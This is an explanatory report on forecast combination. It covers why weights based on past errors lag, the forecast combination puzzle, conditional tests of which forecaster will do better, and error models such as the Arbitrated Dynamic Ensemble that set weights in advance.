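# Predicting Forecasters' Errors to Set Ensemble Weights in Advance

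## Forecast combination and why weights based on past errors lag

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one, usually by taking a weighted average. The quantity might be tomorrow's temperature at an airport or next quarter's GDP growth. The forecasts may come from statistical models, physical simulations or people, and different branches of the literature call these sources experts, base learners or workers. This report calls them all forecasters, and a group of them an ensemble.

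Write $x_{i,t}$ for the forecast that forecaster $i$ makes for time $t$, and $w_{i,t}$ for its weight. The combined forecast is

$$\hat y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{i,t}\,x_{i,t}.$$

The weights usually have to be non-negative and add up to one. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) explain in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* that weights adding up to one keep the combination unbiased (right on average) when every forecaster is unbiased, and that constraints of this kind also rule out extreme weights. The simplest choice is equal weights, $1/N$ each for $N$ forecasters, which needs no data.

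Any other choice of weights needs a measure of how good each forecaster is. This measure is a loss, a penalty for the forecast's error, such as the squared error $(x_{i,t}-y_t)^2$ or the absolute error $|x_{i,t}-y_t|$, where $y_t$ is the outcome. The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, and for an unbiased forecaster it equals the variance of the errors. Most weighting schemes use each forecaster's past losses, which arose under past conditions and may not reflect current ones.

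### Why averaging cancels errors

Suppose one forecaster predicts 18 degrees, another predicts 23, and the temperature turns out to be 20. Their errors are −2 and +3. The average forecast, 20.5, is off by half a degree because the two errors have opposite signs and mostly cancel.

*The Combination of Forecasts*, a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and Granger reprinted in Granger (2001), turned forecast combination into a method. Bates and Granger objected to choosing the better of two forecasts and discarding the other, because the discarded forecast nearly always contains some independent information. It may use different variables or assume a different relationship between them. For airline passenger numbers, their combined forecast could reach a lower mean squared error than either original forecast.

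The algebra for two unbiased forecasters is short. Let their errors have variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and correlation $\rho$, and give the first forecaster the weight $w$. The combined forecast then has the error variance

$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2 .$$

If the two forecasts are equally accurate and $w = 1/2$, the variance of the combined error is $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$. This is half the variance of either forecast's error when the errors are uncorrelated, but only 5% lower when their correlation is 0.9.

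The weight that makes $V$ smallest is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2},$$

and any other weight costs an extra $(w-w^*)^2 D$, where $D$ is the denominator of that fraction, the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. So the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the right weight. This one fact accounts for most of what follows.

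When errors are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to weights inversely proportional to each forecaster's error variance, and the same holds for any number of forecasters. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that when the correlation between two forecasters' errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, the best weight on the less accurate forecaster is negative. For standard deviations of 1 and 2, this happens when the correlation is above 0.5.

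### Weights computed from past errors

Nobody knows the variances in advance, so forecasters' records have to stand in for them. Bates and Granger proposed five ways of doing this, which Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, restate for any number of forecasters. The plainest uses the squared errors $e_{i,s}^2$ over a rolling window of the last $\nu$ steps and ignores correlations:

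$$w_{i,t+1} = \frac{\left(\sum_{s=t-\nu+1}^{t} e_{i,s}^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{j}\left(\sum_{s=t-\nu+1}^{t} e_{j,s}^2\right)^{-1}} .$$

Exponential discounting reduces the weight of errors gradually as they age, instead of dropping them at the edge of the window. The squared error from time $s$ is multiplied by $\gamma^s$ before summing, where $\gamma > 1$, so recent errors count for more.

The US National Weather Service's National Blend of Models combines the output of many weather models, using weights based on their past errors. According to *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2025), it corrects each model's bias, keeps a running loss $L_{i,t} = (1-\alpha)L_{i,t-1} + \alpha\,\ell_{i,t-1}$, and weights each model by $1/L_{i,t}$. Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is model $i$'s loss at time $t$, and $\alpha$ is 0.025 from September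 to May and 0.05 in summer.

A separate tradition, online learning, reached similar rules from game theory. Its basic rule is the exponentially weighted average (EWA), which starts from equal weights and multiplies each one by a factor that shrinks with the latest loss:

$$w_{i,t+1} = \frac{w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{i,t}}}{\sum_j w_{j,t}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{j,t}}} .$$

The learning rate $\eta$ controls how quickly the weights respond to past losses. A value near zero keeps the weights nearly equal, and a very large value puts nearly all the weight on the forecaster with the smallest total loss so far.

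The polynomially weighted average, MLpol, works with regret: the loss of the combined forecast minus the loss of one forecaster, positive when that forecaster did better. Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014), in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, add up each forecaster's regret into a running total $R_{i,t}$ and set

$$w_{i,t+1} = \frac{\eta_{i,t}\,(R_{i,t})_+}{\sum_j \eta_{j,t}\,(R_{j,t})_+}, \qquad \eta_{i,t} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{s\le t}(\hat\ell_s-\ell_{i,s})^2},$$

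where $\hat\ell_s$ is the weighted average of the forecasters' losses and $(\cdot)_+$ turns negative values into zero. A forecaster with a negative total gets no weight.

These rules have guaranteed bounds on their loss. If losses lie between 0 and $M$, EWA with a suitable learning rate has a total loss after $T$ steps at most $M\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$ above that of the best single forecaster, whatever the data. The bound on the average gap per step tends to zero as $T$ grows.

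They can also work well in practice. Pfitzner and colleagues combined raw and statistically corrected weather models at 33 French stations from March 2020 to September 2023. The root mean squared error was 1.41 °C for equal weights, 1.38 °C for MLpol and 1.27 °C for EWA. The best fixed combination, chosen in hindsight, reached 1.23 °C. The pool included some forecasters that were poor on average, and weighting helps most in such pools.

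### A switch from calm to turbulent conditions

Two forecasters, A and B, have uncorrelated errors. A has a mean squared error of 1 in calm periods and 4 in turbulent ones, and B has the reverse. Inverse-error weights learned in a calm period are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. With these weights, the combination's mean squared error in a turbulent period is $0.8^2\times 4 + 0.2^2\times 1 = 2.6$.

| Weights on A and B | Error in calm periods | Error in turbulent periods |
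|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

Just after the switch, the learned weights give twice the error of equal weights and more than three times the error of the right weights. They also do worse than B alone, which has an error of 1.

To see how long the lag lasts, suppose every loss equals its average, which leaves noise aside, and the window covers 20 steps. After $s$ turbulent steps, the weight on A is $0.8 - 0.6\,s/20$, so it takes ten steps to return to equal weights and twenty to reach 0.2. The error averages about 1.45 over those twenty steps, and the turbulent spell must last about 29 steps before the scheme's cumulative error falls to that of equal weights. If conditions change more often than that, the rolling window does worse than equal weights.

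Discounting behaves much the same way. With one update a day, A and B would return to equal weights after about two weeks with the National Blend's summer setting and about four weeks with its setting for the rest of the year.

EWA and MLpol are even slower in their basic form, because they add up losses from the start of the record. After 100 calm steps, B's total loss is 300 higher than A's. The gap shrinks by 3 per turbulent step, so EWA needs 100 steps to restore equal weights. MLpol would give B no weight during those 100 steps and follow A, with an error of 4. Practitioners therefore limit how far back they count losses. Météo-France, the French weather service, runs a related online rule on a sliding window of 60 days.

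The guarantee does not help here. If calm and turbulent spells take up equal time, A and B each average 2.5, so matching the best single forecaster is still worse than using equal weights, which average 1.25. A variant of EWA can nearly match the best fixed combination, but here that combination is equal weights. Only weights that change with the conditions can reach 0.8.

Longer horizons add a further delay. The loss on a forecast issued today for a week ahead cannot be measured until next week, so the weights cannot respond to it before then. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, design their whole scheme around this delay. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026), in *From Many Models, One*, point out that the usual regret guarantees assume one-step forecasts and that longer horizons need separate analysis.

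### The forecast combination puzzle

Apart from the problem of lag, weights that should do better than equal ones often do worse, even where conditions look stable. James Stock and Mark Watson named this finding the forecast combination puzzle. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) quotes their 2004 description of it, that "simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods". The finding had been familiar since at least a 1989 review by Robert Clemen, and it has persisted since the arrival of machine learning. Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series in the M4 forecasting competition.

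Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, show the effect in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of US economic forecasters. They examined all 6,648 groups of three people who had predicted real GDP in more than 40 of the same quarters. The estimated optimal weights were necessarily more accurate than the average on the data used to estimate them, but on new data the average was more accurate in about half of the groups. An earlier version of the work, Elliott (2011), *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, included records as short as 15 quarters, and the average was more accurate on new data in more than half of the groups.

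The main explanation is estimation error. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, traced the puzzle to the error that comes from estimating weights on a finite sample, and found support for the common advice to ignore correlations between forecasters' errors, since estimating them adds more noise. Claeskens and colleagues put it in a formula. If the estimated weight $\hat w$ is independent of the forecasts it multiplies, the variance of the combination rises by

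$$\mathrm{var}(\hat w)\,\mathrm{var}(x_1-x_2).$$

The second factor is the same $D$ as before. Equal weights add $(w^*-\tfrac12)^2 D$ to the expected squared error because they differ from the optimal weight $w^*$, while estimated weights that are right on average add $\mathrm{var}(\hat w)\,D$ because they vary around it. Estimating the weight therefore improves on equal weights only when the standard deviation of $\hat w$ is smaller than the distance between $w^*$ and one half.

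For A and B in a lasting calm period, that distance is 0.3, so a handful of observations is enough. If the two error variances are instead 1 and 1.2, the right weight is 0.545, and the estimate has to be accurate to within 0.045. With uncorrelated, normally distributed errors, that takes roughly 120 past observations, or thirty years of quarterly data, and the resulting weight reduces the error by less than 1%.

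Real forecasters are often more like this second pair. Elliott and Liao found that the survey's forecasters had similar error variances and strongly correlated errors, which leaves little to gain from optimal weights. But estimating those weights for $m$ forecasters from $T$ past observations increases the loss by a fraction of about $(m-1)/T$. With 40 quarters of shared history, the increase is 5% for three forecasters and more than 22% for ten.

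When Ballarin and colleagues combined neural networks to forecast US GDP growth, rules that set weights by accumulated losses clearly beat both equal weights and rolling-window weights. Their theory suggests that this is to be expected when one forecaster is better than the rest by a wide and constant margin, because the regret is then small. A and B do not meet that condition, which fails at every switch.

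Choosing how many past errors to use therefore involves a trade-off. A shorter window makes the weights more current but leaves fewer observations to estimate them from, and Wang and colleagues warn that short windows give noisy weights. A longer window gives steadier weights, but they reflect average conditions that may no longer hold.

### Predicting the next loss

Using evidence beyond each forecaster's recent errors can avoid this lag. If A does badly in turbulence, and some measure of turbulence is available when the forecast is issued, a model can learn that relationship from the whole history and predict each forecaster's loss before the outcome is known. At the switch, such a model would move the weights to 0.2 and 0.8 immediately, before A had done badly. Predicting losses this way is called performance forecasting, and the model that does it is called an error model. Calm periods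 from years ago remain useful to the error model because it groups past data by conditions rather than by date.

For this to work, current information must first predict which forecaster will do better. Kim and colleagues found that a small linear forecasting model's errors were correlated over time on all five standard datasets they examined. Yet a regression on summary statistics of the model's recent input data predicted those errors worse than a constant on every dataset. Their regression tried to predict the signed error of a single forecaster, whereas setting weights requires only the relative size of the forecasters' future errors. A model may be able to predict that a forecast will miss badly without knowing in which direction.

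The prediction must also be good enough to use. Weights from an error model are themselves estimates, and they incur the same squared penalty for every departure from the right weights. A prediction can contain real information and still produce weights so scattered that the plain average is more accurate.

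## Predicting which of two forecasts will do better from current conditions

Econometricians have studied the smallest version of performance forecasting, which has two forecasters and one decision. Let $\ell_{A,t+1}$ and $\ell_{B,t+1}$ be the losses of forecasters A and B on the forecasts they issue at time $t$. The loss difference

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \ell_{A,t+1}-\ell_{B,t+1}$$

is positive when B does better. The error model is a linear regression of past loss differences on a conditioning variable $z$, such as an index of financial stress, whose value the user already knows when the forecasts come out:

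$$\Delta_{s+1} = \theta_0+\theta_1 z_s+u_{s+1}.$$

The estimated equation predicts the next loss difference as $\hat\theta_0+\hat\theta_1 z_t$, where $z_t$ is today's value of $z$. The user can take B's forecast when this prediction is positive and A's otherwise, or turn the prediction into weights.

Take A and B again, whose mean squared errors of 1 and 4 swap when turbulence begins. If $z$ is 0 in calm and 1 in turbulence, the intercept is −3 and the slope is 6, apart from sampling noise. The fitted value is then −3 in calm and +3 in turbulence. A user who follows it always picks the better forecaster and gets a mean squared error of 1, compared with 1.25 for equal weights and 0.8 for the optimal weights.

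When only one forecaster is used, the two forecasters' errors can no longer partly cancel. If the forecasters are unbiased and their errors are uncorrelated, choosing the better one beats equal weights only if the worse one's mean squared error is more than three times as large, as it is for A and B. Positive correlation lowers this threshold, and at a correlation of 0.9 the worse forecaster's mean squared error needs to be only about 11% larger.

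### The Giacomini-White test and decision rule

The usual test for comparing two forecasters, which Diebold and Mariano published in 1995, has the null hypothesis that the average loss difference is zero, $E[\Delta_{t+1}]=0$. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, replaced it with a hypothesis about each moment:

$$E[\Delta_{t+\tau}\mid \mathcal G_t]=0,$$

where $\tau$ is the forecast horizon and $\mathcal G_t$ is the information available at time $t$. Under this hypothesis the two forecasters always have the same conditional loss, so nothing the user knows at time $t$ predicts which will do better. In a 2003 draft, Giacomini and White had argued that the older tests are not necessarily useful for choosing a forecaster in real time.

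Forecasters A and B show the difference between the two hypotheses. Over equal spells of calm and turbulence, their average loss difference is zero, so more data would not show that either is better on average. But at any given moment the expected difference is either −3 or +3, depending on whether conditions are calm or turbulent, so we can predict from current conditions which forecaster will do better.

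To test the conditional hypothesis, the analyst picks a vector $h_t$ of $q$ variables, usually a constant and one conditioning variable. If the hypothesis is true, the product $h_t\Delta_{t+\tau}$ must average zero. Over $P$ forecasts, the test statistic is

$$W = P\,\bar d'\,\hat V^{-1}\,\bar d, \qquad \bar d=\frac1P\sum_t h_t\,\Delta_{t+\tau},$$

where $\hat V$ estimates the variance of $\sqrt P\,\bar d$ and allows for correlation over time when the horizon is longer than one step. Large values count against the hypothesis. The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom, and for a constant and one variable it is 5.99 at the 5% level.

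The decision rule is to regress the loss differences on $h_t$, then choose the forecaster with the lower predicted loss at the current value of $h_t$. The theory requires each forecasting model to use a rolling window of fixed length, so that the errors in its estimated parameters never shrink to zero. The test therefore compares whole methods, including the window length and the estimation procedure, so a good model with too little data can forecast worse than a cruder one.

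The test has a weakness, set out in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*: with rolling-window estimation, the null hypothesis cannot be true, and for many common types of process it fails even without estimation. Some algebra makes this plausible. If the forecasts are $a_t$ and $b_t$ and the best possible forecast is $\mu_t$, the expected difference in squared errors is

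$$(b_t-a_t)(2\mu_t-a_t-b_t).$$

This is zero only if the forecasts agree or $\mu_t$ lies exactly halfway between them. Because the parameters change with every new window, it will not be zero at every step. The hypothesis is therefore already false, so rejecting it provides little information. The accuracy of the rule's choices on new data is more useful evidence.

Loss differences are also noisy. With uncorrelated, normally distributed errors, the loss difference between A and B in turbulence has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 5.8. Even so, about 15 observations, split evenly between calm and turbulence, are enough for the slope to reach twice its standard error. If the two mean squared errors instead switch between 1 and 1.2, this takes about 490 observations, or 40 years of monthly data.

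### Variables that help to choose but not to forecast

A variable that predicts which forecaster will do better can be used to switch between forecasters, which Zhu and Timmermann (2022) call dynamic rotation, or it can be added to the forecasting models. Their paper, *Conditional rotation between forecasting models*, shows when switching succeeds and adding the variable to the models fails.

Take an outcome $y=\beta x+\varepsilon$ and two forecasters. The small one always predicts zero, and the big one predicts $\beta x$. Leaving aside errors in estimating $\beta$, the loss of the small forecaster minus that of the big one is

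$$(\beta x+\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2=\beta^2x^2+2\beta x\varepsilon .$$

Because $\varepsilon^2$ has cancelled, a variable that only indicates when forecasting is hard for everyone does not help choose between the forecasters. A useful variable must correlate with the product $x\varepsilon$, which it can do without correlating with $\varepsilon$ itself.

For example, let $x$ have mean zero and variance one, and let its true coefficient be 1.75 when $z=1$ and 0.25 when $z=-1$, with both values of $z$ equally common and unrelated to $x$. The average coefficient is 1, so the big forecaster predicts $x$. Adding $z$ as another predictor would not improve its forecasts, because $y$ has the same average for both values of $z$. But when $z=-1$, the true coefficient is closer to 0 than to 1, so the small forecaster does better. Its mean squared error beyond the unavoidable noise is 0.06, against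 0.56 for the big one. When $z=1$, the small forecaster's error is 3.06 and the big one's is still 0.56. Using the small forecaster when $z=-1$ and the big one when $z=1$ lowers the average error from 0.56 to 0.31.

A model that included the product $xz$ would remove this excess completely. Zhu and Timmermann argue that users may still prefer to switch because they often cannot see $x$, as when the forecasts come from a survey, and because each extra term in a model adds estimation error.

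Their simulations show how strong the conditioning variable has to be. In each of 5,000 samples they used 100 observations to estimate the big model, 100 to estimate the regression of loss differences, and 200 to test the result. When $x$ explained a little under a quarter of the variance of the outcome, the mean squared error of rotation compared with always using the big forecaster as follows:

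| Correlation of $z$ with $x\varepsilon$ | Change in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | −13.5% |
| 0.38 | −4.7% |
| 0.19 | +0.4% |
| 0.06 | +1.5% |

So a correlation of 0.19 was too weak to help, although trying it did little harm. With the strongest variable, a model containing the product $xz$ did even better than rotation, whose mean squared error was 6% to 11% higher. With weak variables, rotation was up to 2.5% better.

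Rotation also needs forecasters of roughly similar quality. If one is far better in all conditions, the regression's intercept captures its advantage and the conditioning variable adds nothing.

### US inflation and industrial production

Granziera and Sekhposyan (2018) ran the largest of these exercises in *Predicting relative forecasting performance*, a working paper that the *International Journal of Forecasting* later published. They forecast US inflation and industrial production growth one month and one year ahead. Their benchmark was an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past values. Each of their 117 alternatives added one economic variable to it, such as housing starts, an interest rate or the oil price. They re-estimated every model on the latest ten years of data, and the forecasts run from March 1970 to January 2016.

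Averaged over the whole period, few alternatives beat the autoregression significantly. For inflation, only the model with the inflation-adjusted money supply did, with an error about 5% lower a year ahead. (All gains for this study are in root mean squared error.) Industrial production was easier to predict, and models with interest rate spreads did up to 19% better a year ahead. Most of the other significant differences favoured the autoregression.

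Granziera and Sekhposyan then applied the conditional test with 23 conditioning variables, one at a time, and with four summaries of them. The variables fall into four groups:

- the state of the business cycle, such as official recession dates or an unemployment rate above 6%
- financial conditions, such as the stress indices of the regional Federal Reserve banks
- economic uncertainty, from stock market volatility, newspaper coverage and statistical estimates
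- the forecasters' own recent loss differences

The conditional test found differences much more often than the test of average performance. For industrial production, for example, a test of the housing starts model's average performance against the autoregression gives a p-value of 0.27, but the model's gains cluster in recessions. Most of the alternatives that passed the conditional test were better in turbulent times, while the autoregression was good enough in quiet ones. Exceptions included the spread between one-year Treasury yields and the federal funds rate, which helped most when credit was easy. For inflation, many models did worse relative to the autoregression as financial stress rose.

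They turned these findings into forecasts in two ways, one of which was to select a forecast with the Giacomini-White rule, estimating the regression on a rolling ten-year window of loss differences. The rule uses the autoregression by default and switches to the alternative when the fitted loss difference favours it.

The averaging rule weights both forecasters. Define $D_{s+\tau}$ as 1 if the alternative had the smaller squared error and 0 otherwise, and regress it on a constant and the conditioning variable. The fitted value estimates the probability that the alternative will do better, and it becomes the alternative's weight:

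$$w_{1,t}=\hat P\left(e_{1,t+\tau}^2<e_{0,t+\tau}^2\mid z_t\right),\qquad w_{0,t}=1-w_{1,t}.$$

The regression doesn't constrain the weight to lie between zero and one, but the weight stayed in that range in practice. This method is a heuristic, unlike the optimal weights that Gibbs and Vasnev derive for squared errors. It counts wins and ignores their size, so a forecaster that often wins by a little and sometimes loses badly gets too much weight. It works well for A and B. If their errors are uncorrelated and normally distributed, B wins 70% of the time in turbulence, and weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give a mean squared error of 0.85, close to the minimum of 0.8.

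The table gives results from February 1979 onward. The selection column is an average across conditioning variables, and the averaging columns give the largest gain from any combination of model and variable.

| Target and horizon | Models of 117 that selection made better than the autoregression | Largest gain of averaging over the autoregression | Largest gain of averaging over equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
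| Industrial production, one month | 59 | 12% | 4% |
| Industrial production, one year | 66 | 16% | 11% |
| Inflation, one month | 29 | 3.5% | 7% |
| Inflation, one year | 40 | 8.5% | 10.5% |

Selection therefore failed to improve on the autoregression for about half of the models of industrial production and for two thirds or more of the models of inflation. Granziera and Sekhposyan plot only the cases that improved, so the size of the losses in the others is unclear. The largest gain from selection was 21%, but some of the models already did well without switching. Over the same years, the model that used the spread between corporate bond yields and the federal funds rate had an error 12% lower than the autoregression's when forecasting a year ahead.

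Equal weights are a harder benchmark to beat, and here too the published figures are mostly maxima. There are more than 12,000 combinations of model, conditioning variable, target and horizon, and nobody in 1979 could have known which would turn out best. Testing many models also produces false positives: among 117 models with no real difference from the benchmark, about 12 will appear significant by chance at the 10% level. When Granziera and Sekhposyan corrected for this, the number of significant results fell substantially, though the conditional test still found many more than the test of average performance.

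Two further results suggest that the conditioning variables were informative. When Granziera and Sekhposyan dropped the variable from the averaging rule and kept only the constant, the rule seldom did better than the full version. A stricter selection rule, which switched to the alternative only when the regression coefficients were statistically significant, did slightly worse because it rarely switched, which suggests that even a weak prediction can be worth acting on.

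Recent differences between forecasters' losses were the most reliable conditioning variable a year ahead, for both targets. Past errors were therefore still useful as one input to a regression that estimates how long an advantage lasts. Summaries of many conditioning variables did at least as well as single ones, so the user doesn't have to pick one.

### Data that nobody had at the time

Granziera and Sekhposyan used data as they stood in September 2016 for the whole exercise, because archives of earlier versions don't go back far enough for most of their conditioning variables. Statistical agencies revise economic data for years, and official recession dates appear only after a delay, so a forecaster in 1985 could not have run quite the same regressions.

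Zhu and Timmermann tested this by rotating between two forecasts of US inflation, as measured by the GDP price index: the Federal Reserve staff's Greenbook forecast and the average forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The data cover 1968 to 2014, and the regression used a rolling ten-year window. They measured actual inflation in two ways, using the revised figures available in December 2020 and the figures available two quarters after the quarter in question. The table gives the mean squared error of rotation divided by that of the Greenbook, so values below 1 mean that rotation was more accurate.

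| Quarters ahead | Revised data, unemployment gap | Revised data, recent loss differences | Early data, unemployment gap | Early data, recent loss differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 |

With revised data, rotation beats the better forecaster by 10% to 20% at every horizon. With early data, most of that gain disappears, leaving about 7% at the two longer horizons when rotation is based on recent loss differences. This is partly because the Greenbook's advantage over the survey was larger on early data at three of the four horizons, which left less to gain from switching. But two quarters ahead, its advantage was about 20% on both early and revised data, and the gain from rotation still fell from 20% to nothing.

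The early figures are the fairer test, since a user can only learn from losses measured against published data. On them, rotation based on recent loss differences was 20% to 28% more accurate than the survey, but always using the Greenbook would have given about the same improvement. Rotation would have helped a user who did not know in advance which source was better to come close to the better one's accuracy. Zhu and Timmermann did not compare rotation with equal weights in this application.

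### Stock returns and thresholds

Stock returns are not revised later, though the data used to predict them may be, but they are very hard to predict. Zhu and Timmermann forecast the quarterly return on the S&P 500 above the Treasury bill rate from 1967 to 2019. The small forecaster was the average return over the previous 20 years. The big forecaster added one of 17 standard predictors, such as the dividend yield. It was less accurate than the small one with 16 of the 17.

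Rotation with the unemployment gap as the conditioning variable did slightly worse than the historical mean overall, beating it for only three of the 17 predictors. It beat the big forecaster for ten, by as much as 23%, and was never more than 1% worse. Equal weights on the 17 big forecasters reduced the mean squared error by 2.3% relative to the historical mean, and rotating between this average and the historical mean did about as well. Adding the conditioning variable and its product with the predictor to the big model did worse than rotation for all 17 predictors, which agrees with the simulations for weak variables.

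A linear regression may also be the wrong shape. If an advantage appears only beyond some level of the conditioning variable, a straight line will blur it. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, test for a jump at an unknown level $\gamma$. In its simplest form, their model is

$$\Delta_{t+1}=\mu+\theta\,\mathbf 1(z_t\ge\gamma)+u_{t+1},$$

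where $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The null hypothesis is that $\mu$ and $\theta$ are both zero. Since $\gamma$ has no meaning when $\theta$ is zero, the usual chi-squared thresholds do not apply, and the test needs its own.

With this test, Odendahl and colleagues found that the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates predicted stock returns from 1966 to 2011 better than the historical mean when GDP growth was low, though not on average. The Giacomini-White test of average performance did not detect these gains, which they describe as small. Job vacancies and durable goods orders helped predict industrial production when financial conditions were tight, much as Granziera and Sekhposyan had found, though the two studies share an author and cover much of the same period. Because these tests use the historical record as a whole, they do not show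 that a user who had to estimate the threshold as data arrived would have forecast better.

### Dropping forecasters with poor predicted performance

With more than two forecasters, a user can drop those with high predicted losses and weight the rest equally. Borup and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting bond return predictability*, did this for monthly returns on US Treasury bonds above the one-month bill rate. Their six forecasters were five regressions on standard predictors, such as yield spreads, and a benchmark that assumes a constant expected return.

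Each month, they regressed the previous ten years of loss differences between forecasters on a single conditioning variable and ranked the forecasters by predicted loss. They then ran a version of the Giacomini-White test that compares several forecasters at once. If the test rejected equal performance, they dropped the forecaster with the highest predicted loss and repeated the test on the rest. The combined forecast was the plain average of the remaining forecasts, which could come from anywhere from one to all six forecasters.

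They tried two conditioning variables: the Purchasing Managers' Index, a monthly survey of business conditions released on the first business day of the month, and an index of macroeconomic uncertainty. For comparison, they also dropped forecasters based on average past loss alone. The table gives the percentage reduction in mean squared error relative to the constant-return benchmark from 2000 to 2018.

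| Method | 2-year bond | 3-year bond | 4-year bond | 5-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on all predictors | 6.08 | 5.28 | 4.89 | 4.58 |
| Dropping by past losses | 6.66 | 5.31 | 5.25 | 4.81 |
| Dropping by predicted loss, business survey | 7.98 | 5.64 | 5.11 | 6.16 |
| Dropping by predicted loss, uncertainty | 9.86 | 6.77 | 6.09 | 4.98 |

Dropping forecasts by predicted loss beat equal weights in all eight cases, significantly at the 5% level in four, and beat dropping them by past losses in seven. Most of the benefit came from averaging, since no single predictor reliably beat the benchmark, while equal weights beat it for every bond. Using predicted losses reduced mean squared error by a further 0.2% to 4% relative to equal weights, with the largest reduction for the two-year bond.

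The gains follow the opposite pattern from those in industrial production. The bond predictors worked when the economy was strong and uncertainty was low, and the constant-return benchmark was hard to beat otherwise. For the two-year bond, the procedure kept the benchmark in 97% of months with low economic activity and in 33% of months with high activity. A rule of thumb such as "use the simpler forecaster in quiet times" does not carry over to other problems, so the user has to estimate the relationship each time.

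Comparing forecasters in pairs becomes unwieldy as the pool grows, since six forecasters make 15 pairs and 50 make 1,225. With linear regression, the user can instead regress each forecaster's loss on the same variables over the same window. The difference between two forecasters' fitted losses is exactly the fitted value from regressing their loss difference on those variables. One regression per forecaster therefore produces the same ranking as all the pairwise regressions.

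## Training one error model for each forecaster

A linear regression on one or two conditioning variables can learn only simple links between conditions and losses. Machine learning researchers separately developed the same design, with one regression per forecaster, but they used a flexible model instead of a straight line and a detailed description of the recent past instead of the conditioning variables.

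The idea began with classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Ortega, Koppel and Argamon (2001), in *Arbitrating among competing classifiers using learned referees*, assumed that each classifier is most reliable in some part of the data. They trained a "referee" for each classifier to learn which part, and for each new case they used the classifier with the highest estimated reliability. In several domains this method, called arbitrating, was significantly more accurate than voting among the classifiers. Accuracy rose greatly when the referees could also use intermediate concepts from inside the classifiers as features.

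In arbitrating, a referee is an error model for a classifier. Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues adapted the idea to numerical forecasts in *Arbitrated Ensemble for Time Series Forecasting* (2017), which introduced the Arbitrated Dynamic Ensemble (ADE). The main change from arbitrating is that ADE averages several forecasters instead of choosing one. Their longer paper, *Arbitrage of forecasting experts* (2018), revised the method and tested it on 62 series.

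### How ADE makes a forecast

ADE gives the forecasters and their error models the same features: the last $K$ values of the series and seven statistics that summarise them (mean, standard deviation, skewness, local trend, serial correlation, long-range dependence and a measure of chaos). In the tests, $K$ ranged from 6 to 30, depending on the series. ADE uses no outside information, such as an index of financial stress, so it can only detect conditions that affect the series. The standard deviation of recent values could help it detect the start of turbulence, when forecasters A and B swap places in accuracy.

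An error model must learn from the errors its forecaster makes on new data. Errors on the forecaster's training data are too small, and for a very flexible forecaster they can be close to zero. The original arbitrating method collected errors only after the classifiers were in use, so its error models, called referees, had little training data at first.

ADE gets its examples by splitting the training data into ten consecutive blocks. It trains every forecaster on the first block and records the errors on the second, then trains on the first two blocks and records the errors on the third, and so on to the last block. With 1,500 training observations, this gives about 1,350 out-of-sample errors per forecaster. ADE then retrains the forecasters on all the training data. The early errors come from forecasters trained on only 150 or 300 observations, so for methods that need a lot of data, these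 errors can be larger than those of the final forecasters.

The error model for each forecaster is a separate random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides past cases into groups with similar features and predicts the average outcome in the group that the new case falls into. Here the outcome is the forecaster's absolute error, $|x_{i,s}-y_s|$, so the predicted error $\hat e_{i,t+1}$ is roughly the average error that forecaster $i$ made in similar conditions.

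Before using these predictions, ADE removes the half of the forecasters with the largest mean absolute error over the last 50 steps. They get no weight in the next forecast but can return later. Because this step uses past errors, it reintroduces some of their lag. If A and B belonged to a larger pool and turbulence began after a long calm spell, B's average error over the last 50 steps would stay above A's for about 25 steps, and ADE could exclude B during that time even though B's error model correctly predicted a small error. Cerqueira and colleagues removed only half of the forecasters because a forecaster with average performance can quickly become important.

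### From predicted errors to weights

ADE reverses the sign of the predicted errors, rescales them so that the worst remaining forecaster gets 0 and the best gets 1, and divides by the total. The range between best and worst cancels, which leaves

$$w_{i,t+1}=\frac{\hat e_{\max}-\hat e_{i,t+1}}{\sum_j\left(\hat e_{\max}-\hat e_{j,t+1}\right)},$$

where $\hat e_{\max}$ is the largest predicted error among the remaining forecasters. Each forecaster's weight is therefore proportional to its lead over the worst one.

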